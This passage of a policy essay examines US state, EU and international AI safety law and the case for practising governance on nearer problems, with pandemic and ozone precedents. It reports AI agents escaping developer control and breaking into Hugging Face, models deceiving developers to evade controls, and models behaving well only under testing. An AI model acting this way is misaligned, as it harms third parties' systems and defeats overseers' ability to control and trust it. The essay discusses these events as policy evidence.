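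California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is consistent with the law's wording, which counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A case where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

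SB 1047 had a wider definition. It covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, when the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed whether the break-in raised that risk, but their case would have been harder to make. Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

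The gap is serious because airlines and nuclear operators learn from small failures. A rule that requires a report only after a death or a near-disaster captures little of this experience. The regular summaries on internal use may fill part of the gap, since they are supposed to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight. However, the companies write these summaries themselves and submit them to the state in confidence.

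In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI says that it has since strengthened its safeguards and that every major laboratory has identified the same problem.

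The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation by each defendant, but Bonta is also asking for binding orders to change how OpenAI works and for the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither. This partly supports the case for practising on nearer problems first, because lawyers are applying rules made for ordinary business misconduct to a loss of control. But as with any liability rule, they could act only after the event.

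### New York and Illinois follow

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly weakened. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. She objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

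The final version, which she signed in March 2026, copies most of California's definitions and duties and drops the ban on risky releases. It also cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

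New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

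Illinois brought back independent audits, which the other two states had dropped. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

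California also considered requiring audits in SB 53. A July 2025 draft from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required them from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. Illinois chose a date two years earlier than the one in California's draft. According to the Daily Herald, Illinois legislators amended their bill to clarify who could act as an auditor, protect companies' confidential information and rule out lawsuits by private citizens, partly in response to concerns from Senate Republicans and Anthropic.

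### How Europe's law came to cover frontier models

The EU went further than any American state, using a law it first designed for other problems. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 classified AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, including software that screens job applicants. This scheme had no obvious place for a model with many uses, such as one that could write poems, screen applicants or help a hacker.

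Member states began discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021, at first mainly to exempt it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a week later member states agreed a position that would extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament added its own rules for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead, but the deal in December kept binding duties and created a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk".

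The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that companies must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the chapter also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties also bind companies that do not sign. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine providers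 up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This history can be read as a success for practising on nearer problems. When ChatGPT made powerful models a political issue and opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, the EU already had a bill in progress, with definitions, a system of penalties, and negotiators who had worked on the subject for more than a year. A separate law on frontier models might not have survived opposition from France, Germany and Italy.

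But European regulators could not have learnt to supervise frontier models by first supervising nearer problems such as hiring software. The duties for systemic-risk models took effect a year before the date set for most of the rules on high-risk uses, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules further. The duties also took little from the original scheme. They depend on computing power and on safety frameworks of the kind that frontier developers had already begun to write, whereas the 2021 draft depended on how people used a system. The EU case therefore supports the idea that an earlier law can help a later one pass, but gives almost no support to the claim that regulators learn transferable skills along the way.

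California legislated on catastrophic AI risk without attaching it to a nearer problem. SB 53 deals only with frontier models, and its findings cite the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing an earlier bill on catastrophic risk, not the laws on nearer harms that he had praised in his veto message. The vetoed bill started the process that led to SB 53, so legislators did get a kind of practice, but on the long-term problem itself.

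### Why disclosure passed more easily than liability

The main measures share more reporting duties than hard limits.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force | In force from January 2027 | In force |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Yearly compliance audit by outsiders | Yes | No | No | No, though the Code calls for outside testing of many models |
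| Limit on risky releases | Yes | No | No | Yes for companies that sign, by their own criteria |
| Largest penalty | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computing | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. The law made this practice compulsory, which required little change from the more careful companies and put pressure on the others.

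Legislators can also support disclosure without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, since those who expect the reports to show little danger can vote for it alongside those who expect them to be alarming. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, because the law produces information that later policies can use. A ban on "unreasonable risk" is harder to agree on, because somebody must decide how much risk is reasonable, and a company may lose an expensive product if its risk is judged too high.

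The effects of uncertainty and lobbying are hard to separate. Companies that dislike a rule for commercial reasons can point to real gaps in the evidence, and a governor can cite those gaps without mentioning the companies. But uncertainty alone can't explain the American results, since the EU adopted larger penalties and a form of release condition on much the same evidence. The Code made the condition easier to accept by letting each company define acceptable risk.

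Liability rules specific to AI have failed in Europe too. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU did update its general law on defective products to cover software, including AI, and the new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Companies were less able to present that change as an attack on AI because the law also covers ordinary products.

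Someone still has to check what companies disclose. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The suit against OpenAI fits this criticism fairly well, since the state began its formal investigation after OpenAI had already made the incident public.

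### Washington's attempts to override the states

The American laws could also be struck down or overridden. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The privacy group EPIC has fought each such move since, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress can override state law, however, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

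In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in the House of Representatives that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which neither California nor New York requires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

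Congress had still not overridden the state laws by early December. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article in *Lawfare*, predicts that the mixture of state laws will persist after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, though it describes a federal standard as possible. A federal law could be stronger than SB 53, as the draft's audits suggest. But three states have similar laws, and a company has to satisfy all of them, whereas a single federal bargain could replace them all with something weaker.

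### Promises between governments

International action has produced much less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

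Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal is not binding, but it sets a deadline against which governments can be judged.

The United States and China have agreed to keep talking about AI. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China called for AI to remain "always under human control" in its account of the meeting, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The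 AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither statement commits either country to limit AI models or allow inspections. The incident channel could still be useful in a crisis if both governments use it.

### How much of the difficulty remains

Governments can act on long-term AI risks before a catastrophe. In about two years, four legislatures passed rules that either name loss of control over AI or cover it in their definitions, despite wide disagreement among experts.

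Governments have still found it hard to impose costly limits because of a danger that most people have not seen. The American states dropped such limits to get their laws passed, the EU let companies choose the standard, and the great powers have not agreed on any such limits. The laws are also too new for anyone to know whether they reduce risk. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and it did not require anyone to report the most prominent failure of control in that time.

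That failure may make the next law easier to pass. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a California bill to slow the development of advanced AI. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill as setting "speed limits". Newsom rejected a much milder restraint in 2024 for lack of evidence. If the state's complaint is right, legislators voting on the new bill will have as evidence an incident involving 700 agents and a break-in that lasted two and a half days.

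## The argument for practising on nearer problems, premise by premise

By late 2026, policy aimed directly at long-term AI risks had produced disclosure duties in three American states, stricter rules in Europe and vague promises between governments. People who think this is too little can keep pressing for more, but the practice argument is that it would be better to work on nearer problems first.

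### How the argument developed

An early version of this argument appeared in December 2015 in *Even if we can’t lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It was a response to people who thought it too early to act on technologies that did not yet exist. 80,000 Hours granted that waiting had advantages, since people would later know what form a technology took, how to make it safer and whom to persuade. People in the 1920s could not have changed nuclear weapons policy, but they could have trained security experts, improved relations between states and built competent organisations, all of which takes decades. If a memo arrived in 2050 announcing that smarter-than-human AI was five years away, it would be too late to begin this work.

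80,000 Hours also wanted better forecasting inside governments and armed forces, and people with the contacts and detailed proposals to change policy quickly. Hardly any of this requires governing a nearer AI problem. An official could study AI risk for ten years without regulating a product, for example. The article gave a reason to prepare early, but left open whether practising on nearer problems is a good way to do it.

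Caleb Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, from July 2026, comes closer. Watney, who had recently become head of public policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues for building capable institutions across a wide range of AI issues because "the underlying building blocks of institutional capacity are the same". He thinks a government that can respond quickly to AI-enabled cyberattacks is also more likely to have a drug regulator that can cope with AI-designed medicines. Congress will legislate on many AI issues besides catastrophic risk, and in his view each occasion can build or squander expertise, trust and coalitions. He gives the example of a congressional staffer who works with you on skilled-worker visas and a year later is the person you need for a science funding reform.

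Watney took his title from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that no master plan would make new technologies safe. The nuclear institutions that followed took about 25 years to build, and Watney expects that we will have far less time with AI.

### Six premises

Neither 80,000 Hours nor Watney sets the argument out step by step. To justify working on nearer problems first, it needs six premises:

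1. Direct policy can achieve little against long-term AI risks now.
2. Some nearer problem resembles the later one in the ways that matter.
3. Governing the nearer problem builds skills, institutions or precedents.
4. These last until people need them.
5. They transfer to the later problem.
6. The gain is larger than it would be if people spent the same effort on the later problem directly.

Governing the nearer problem helps with the later one only if it builds something that lasts and transfers. The argument depends less on direct policy being weak. That weakness makes it easier to show that practice is the better choice, but practice could still be better if direct policy worked fairly well.

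### How little direct policy can do

Clark's story of the overworked policymaker gave one reason to expect little from direct policy: officials must put a lot into every measure and get little credit for it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that early rules tend to target the wrong things. He says Anthropic has seen this several times with its own voluntary safety rules. When the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, it was likely to end up doing 95 per cent of its compliance work on items that mattered very little and missing some of the biggest risks. Rewriting such a list is much harder for a legislature than for a company. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in 2025 and left stricter rules for later.

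In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) see "no realistic chance" that the United States or Europe will soon adopt either of two more ambitious proposals, a treaty against frontier AI development or a moratorium on building data centres. They also think both would be bad policy.

This premise may be going out of date, and Amodei himself has changed his mind about it. He now thinks the risks are "clearly here" and wants rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei runs a company that would have to obey such rules, and his support doesn't mean that Congress will pass them. Still, the claim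 that direct policy can achieve almost nothing was much stronger in 2015 than it is now.

### Resemblance and learning

How closely the nearer problem must resemble the later one depends on what officials hope to learn from it. An agency can practise hiring engineers or protecting trade secrets with almost any technical product, including biased hiring software. But it can't practise catching a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test unless it has such a model. Biased hiring software is nearly useless for this, because its faults may be hard to find but it does not change its behaviour during tests to conceal them.

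Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. But Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel's hypothesis that creating a broadly capable AI is "qualitatively different" from creating a narrow one. If so, regulators might learn habits from years of working on narrow systems that they would later have to unlearn.

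Goertzel's hypothesis was a stronger objection when most AI products did one job. Today the same frontier model can screen job applicants, write software and act as an agent, so a regulator who examines it for a present harm is also studying a forerunner of the systems that might cause the later harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face resemble those systems more closely. The main difference from the worst scenarios is that OpenAI got a second chance, and it is an open question whether anyone can practise for a failure that doesn't allow one.

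People learn from practising on a well-matched problem only if somebody does the work properly. Watney proposes an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The new agency would reconstruct accidents and near misses, and its staff could learn which records to demand from a company and how to tell whether a problem came from a faulty model or a careless user. He also wants more funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. He estimates that it would need about $84 million a year to carry out the government's AI Action Plan.

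New York City's poorly enforced hiring law suggests that governing a problem can build very little state capacity. Watney fears that a major scandal over a government's own use of AI could do more harm, by turning people against building that capacity for years. People improve with practice when they find out whether they did well. The great advantage of nearer problems is that governments can get this feedback from them, but they have to pay somebody to collect it.

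### Lasting and transferring

In 2015, 80,000 Hours was thinking of careers that would peak in 20 or 30 years. That leaves plenty of time to learn skills, but also enough time for officials to retire and agencies to lose those skills. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies now see a realistic chance that AI systems will begin improving themselves in a loop within one or two years. On that timetable, skills would not have to last long, but officials would have hardly any time to acquire them. Watney admits that there may not be a decade for trial and error, and hopes to compress the learning into a few years. Practice therefore seems best suited to a danger perhaps five or ten years away.

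Government can lose skills faster through political change than through retirement. Watney worries that one administration will build institutions that the next one guts, so he suggests seeking support from both parties from the start. A rule may also outlast its usefulness. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

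The next premise is that the skills and rules that survive will be useful on a different problem. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) accept that existing rules will not always suit later AI problems. But they think these rules often give governments second-best tools they can use at once, and that using them is usually better than waiting for new ones. California's suit against OpenAI, brought under a general law on business practices, is a fair example.

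The skills most likely to transfer are general ones, such as competent management and good relations with Congress. These would help with nearly any problem, so they are no reason to practise on hiring software rather than drug approval or road safety. The choice of problem matters more for specialised skills, such as measuring bias in hiring decisions, but these are the least likely to help against loss of control. Governments' long experience with pandemics and nuclear weapons could show how much transfers in practice.

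### Building the capacity directly

Even if practice works, another approach may work better. Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend lavishly on becoming able to regulate later. Governments would protect whistleblowers, recruit technical staff, learn to evaluate models and require AI companies to share information. Given the stakes, Winter and Bullock think even a 5 per cent chance that a measure will help justifies its cost.

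They agree with supporters of practice that capacity takes years to build, but they would build it for transformative AI itself, so it would not have to transfer from another problem. This is a stronger alternative to practice than a treaty that is bound to fail, because it is cheap and politically possible. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all of their recommendations.

The best defence of practising on nearer problems is that an agency can't stay competent without cases. Its lawyers may write an excellent procedure for withdrawing a dangerous model, but they won't know whether it works until a company fights it in court. Its engineers may leave if they have nothing to investigate. Hiring software and chatbots provide the agency with complaints to look into and companies that will contest its decisions. But frontier models now provide some cases too, and the more they provide,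 the less reason there is to practise on anything else.

### Rules that nobody can take back

Practising means making mistakes and correcting them, which is a problem if governments rarely undo theirs. Clark raised this concern in 2024, while looking back on OpenAI's release of GPT-2. He worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of that language model for fear of misuse.

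Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, found that OpenAI had predicted the right misuses, such as spam and impersonation, but that they came later than it expected, with much better models, and did less damage. OpenAI had not predicted what was probably the most disruptive use, which was churning out low-grade text for money. Clark suspects that withholding the model encouraged others to copy it. By his rough and deliberately cautious estimate, the cost of training such a model fell from $100,000 to $500 in five years, so he doubts that anyone could have controlled it for long.

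He concluded that people should be wary of giving governments new powers based on such forecasts. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote, meaning that any power a government receives today becomes the minimum it will have in future. He opposed licences for AI development and new agencies to enforce compliance, and pointed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's apparent effect on reactor building in the United States.

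If he is right, a country may have to live permanently with a rule it adopted for practice. A government that regulated chatbots badly in order to learn would gain some experience, but the bad law could remain. Winter and Bullock also think that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, though they consider their own proposals too mild to invite abuse. Clark supports those proposals but doubts that they are too mild to be abused, because a determined government can use a power far more forcefully than its drafters imagined.

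Recent AI policy doesn't fit the ratchet very well. The European Commission has proposed delaying its rules on high-risk uses, New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the federal government has tried to override state laws. Watney's fear that each new administration will gut the last one's institutions is nearly the opposite of Clark's. Both fears could still come true if a legal power stayed on the books after everyone who knew how to use it had left, and that would be the worst outcome for practice.

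One way to reduce the danger is to practise on tasks that need little new power. Clark still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society, which he thought would be useful in any future. Monitoring would give officials experience of testing models and dealing with companies, but not of refusing an application or ordering a recall, which they would probably find hardest in an emergency. They would need real authority to learn those tasks, perhaps under a law with an expiry date.

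### Five arguments that do not depend on practice

People often confuse the practice argument with other reasons to start with nearer problems. Those reasons are worth separating from it because each could hold even if nobody became any better at governing.

An early law can set a precedent. Precedents are one product of practice, but they can help even when the officials involved have learnt nothing. The EU's AI Act set a useful precedent for regulating frontier models before regulators had enforced any of it. Early rules are also hard to repeal, which is an advantage for anyone who wants strict rules later.

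Working on a nearer problem can also bring together people who would otherwise quarrel. Baum thinks the important division is between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. He would like the second group to include both people worried about bias and people worried about superintelligence, and to support policies that address both concerns. Because researchers and policymakers are more interested in near-term AI, he expects that emphasising it will often be useful. Stix and Maas describe a quarrel in nanotechnology. A public dispute in 2003 between the researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas think nanotechnologists missed a chance to influence policy together. Members of a coalition need to trust each other, and they might gain that trust even from a campaign that failed.

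A third argument concerns measures with more than one benefit. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, cites evidence that most people care little about the distant future. In research by Johannesson and Johansson, people discounted lives saved in 20 years at 25 per cent a year, so that one life saved today counted for about as much as 87 saved in 20 years. Baum therefore recommends looking for co-benefits (benefits unrelated to the catastrophe) and fitting precautions into things people already do. For example, energy-efficient buildings reduce emissions, but their owners may want them just to save money.

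A measure with co-benefits reduces the catastrophic risk itself, so it doesn't depend on the gains from practice lasting or transferring. Baum thinks most of the total risk of global catastrophe could be reduced without asking anyone to care about the far future. But he makes an exception for measures that require great sacrifice, such as giving up a promising technology. This exception matters for AI because strict limits on frontier models might be such a measure.

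Nearer problems may also help cause the later catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond, whether or not it is itself a catastrophe. War between great powers is the usual example. The paper argues that existing AI could be a risk factor by changing who holds power and damaging the information people rely on. For instance, fear of falling behind in AI could push rival countries to cut back on safety and cooperation and invest in autonomous weapons.

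Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's examples include a 2021 dispute over Australia's proposal to make technology platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before they reached an agreement. Companies can put this kind of pressure on governments without AGI. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, curbing the power of such companies would lower existential risk even if governments learnt nothing by doing it. However, they present the causal links as plausible hypotheses and do not estimate the size of the effects.

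Finally, people can agree on a measure while disagreeing about why they want it. Stix and Maas borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. They recommend it when a disagreement looks impossible to settle soon but both sides want to solve an urgent practical problem. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about when people agreed on a list of rights despite differing over their philosophical basis. In AI policy, Stix and Maas suggest that both camps could study how regulators come under the influence of the companies they regulate, or why laboratories cut corners. They recognise that such agreements are brittle and may settle on vague principles, so they offer them as a stopgap. Such an agreement might produce a policy quickly, but it would leave the deeper dispute unresolved.

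### Incident reporting under each argument

A rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents could appeal to supporters of all these arguments.

| Argument | What the reporting rule would do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Teach officials to check and investigate reports | Too few reports arrive, or nobody studies them |
| Precedent | Make a wider reporting duty easier to pass | A court or Congress overturns the first one |
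| Coalition-building | Get the two camps used to working together | They fall out over which incidents count |
| Shared benefits | Protect today's users and also reveal early signs of lost control | The two purposes need different information |
| Present harms as causes | Help to stop hacking or manipulation that weakens society | Those harms turn out to have little effect on catastrophic risk |
| Agreement without shared reasons | Pass with votes from people who want it for different reasons | The wording is too vague to enforce |

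The law's supporters would still want different rules. Those interested in practice should want a low threshold, so that officials see many small failures, and should want investigators to follow them up. Those interested in precedent may accept a high threshold to get the law passed.

California's SB 53 has been far more useful as a precedent than as practice. New York soon copied most of it, but the law gave California's officials no right to a report on the Hugging Face break-in, one of the year's most instructive cases. An investigator of the kind Watney wants would have examined the break-in routinely. Amodei's proposal would also help, because it would require companies to report safety incidents promptly in each of his four areas, including loss of control.

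### How much would have to transfer

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a government can reduce a later risk by 1 unit if it works on that risk directly. If it spends the same effort practising on a nearer problem, it gains 10 units of skill, which have a 50 per cent chance of lasting until they are needed. Suppose also that each unit of skill that transfers reduces the later risk by 1 unit.

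If t is the share of lasting skill that transfers, the expected yield of practice is 10 × 0.5 × t, or 5t units. Practice is the better choice if 5t is greater than 1, which requires more than 20 per cent of the lasting skill to transfer. This threshold changes a good deal with the other assumptions.

| Yield of direct effort | Transfer needed if skill has a 25% chance of lasting | 50% chance | 80% chance |
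|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 20% | 10% | 6.25% |
| 1 unit | 40% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 2 units | 80% | 40% | 25% |

With a 50 per cent chance of lasting, practice could never be the better choice if direct effort yielded 5 units or more. Amodei's change of mind therefore matters even to people who think practice works. If direct policy is becoming more effective, practice has to achieve more each year to be worth choosing instead.

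If the units are percentage points off the probability of catastrophe, a 50 per cent chance of removing two points lowers the overall probability by as much as removing one point for certain, so it isn't reckless to choose an option that yields nothing half the time. A more serious weakness of the example is that the government must choose one option or the other. The first few people assigned to either task would probably achieve more than the hundredth, so a mixture may well be best. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that work on the nearer problem will draw attention away from the later one.

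The calculation also leaves out the people whom the nearer problem is harming today. Better enforcement of hiring law might help thousands of job applicants, and that could justify the work even if none of the skill transferred. Their benefit should be counted separately because it does not reduce the later risk, and adding it to the 5t units would overstate the value of practice as preparation. If only 10 per cent of the skill transferred, practice would yield half a unit, against 1 unit from direct effort. The government would then have to decide whether helping today's applicants was worth giving up the other half a unit.

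## Whether lessons carry over: pandemics, ozone, nuclear weapons and gain-of-function research

Nobody knows how much skill would carry over from a nearer AI problem to a later one, because no government has yet dealt with both. But governments have often faced a smaller problem before a larger one of roughly the same kind, and there are records of how they used the experience. These cases are weaker evidence than experiments would be, because countries differ in many ways besides their past, and people remember famous successes and failures better than lessons that made little difference.

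### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a South Korean man came home from the Middle East with MERS, a coronavirus disease that has killed about a third of known patients. He visited several clinics and hospitals before anyone diagnosed it, and for more than two weeks the government refused to name the hospitals where the virus was spreading. MERS infected 186 people and killed 38. It was the largest outbreak outside the Middle East, and it humiliated the health authorities.

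South Korea then changed the rules that had failed. Within weeks the National Assembly gave officials the power to trace infected people through phone and payment-card records, and required them to tell the public where those people had been. A procedure introduced in 2016 let regulators approve a new test in an emergency without the usual clinical evidence. In December 2019 the disease control agency rehearsed its response to a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown coronavirus.

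On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases of Covid-19, officials called more than twenty companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and promised to approve tests quickly. They approved the first test eight days later. By mid-March South Korea had tested more than 250,000 people, while the UK, with a larger population, had tested fewer than 50,000.

There is good evidence that lessons carried over here, at least for testing, because each step can be traced, from a failure in 2015 to a rule in 2016 to the rule's use in 2020. It is harder to say how many lives this saved. South Korea recorded about 900 Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2020 and the UK more than 70,000, but South Korea also has no open land border, and its people were quick to wear masks. A country could also do very well without such experience. New Zealand had no comparable outbreak to learn from and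 had planned mainly for influenza, but it closed its borders, aimed to eliminate the virus, and recorded 25 deaths in 2020.

### The UK's exercises

The UK had practised too. In October 2016 more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation that began in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. Because it started so late, the exercise tested how hospitals and care homes would cope with a virus that was already widespread, but not whether anyone could have stopped it earlier. The national strategy of 2011 assumed that stopping it was impossible.

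That assumption was reasonable for influenza, because one case leads to the next within a few days and contact tracers have little time to find people before they infect others. British planners applied what they had learnt about flu to Covid-19, which spread a little more slowly in 2020 and so gave tracers a better chance.

The UK had also rehearsed for a coronavirus, so the choice of disease does not explain everything. In February 2016 it held a smaller exercise, called Alice, in which MERS arrived in England. Participants asked for work on quarantine and community testing, and for a briefing on South Korea's recent MERS outbreak. They identified some of the same lessons as the South Koreans at almost the same time, but the UK did not build a testing system based on them.

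The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It also criticised the failure to learn from past exercises and outbreaks, and the lack of a test, trace and isolate system that could expand quickly. Many of the recommendations from Cygnus were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved officials to preparations for leaving the EU without a deal. Warnings are easier to recognise after a disaster than before it, but the Cygnus recommendations had been made before the pandemic.

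### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

Researchers have also looked for the effects of preparation across many countries. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first, the UK second, South Korea ninth and New Zealand thirty-fifth.

A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful relationship between pandemic preparedness scores and either Covid-19 infection rates or the share of infected people who died, up to September 2021. Trust in government and in other people predicted infections better. If that relationship is causal, raising people's trust in each other to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections.

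A 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* by Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, reached a more favourable result. It compared excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times), adjusted for the age of each population, and found that countries with higher scores did better. Using excess deaths and adjusting for age both make sense, since a country with good laboratories finds more of its infections and a country with good hospitals has more old people. But the scores still missed a lot, because they could show that a country had a plan and laboratories but not whether its government would use them in time. Judging whether an AI agency had gained anything from practice would pose the same difficulty, and watching it handle an incident would reveal more than counting its procedures.

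### Why the ozone treaty was a poor model for climate

Climate negotiators in the 1990s had a recent success to copy. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1985 to cooperate, without setting limits. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and gave poorer countries ten extra years. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol.

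The climate treaties followed much the same sequence. Countries reached a general agreement in 1992, then the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set targets and deadlines for rich countries but not for poorer ones. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, Canada withdrew in 2011, and global emissions kept rising.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the Montreal and Kyoto protocols in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He cited official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion, or about $170 for every dollar spent. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained more than $60 for every dollar spent. For Kyoto, he used an estimate of $12 billion in benefits and $325 billion in costs, or less than 4 cents for every dollar spent.

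These figures depend on how one values lives and discounts the distant future, and more recent estimates of climate damage are higher. Kyoto's benefits were also small partly because the treaty required so little. But the gap is so wide that even large corrections would not close it. American negotiators were no worse at diplomacy in 1997 than in 1987, but the United States wanted the 1987 treaty for its own sake, while the Senate opposed the 1997 one in advance by 95 votes to none.

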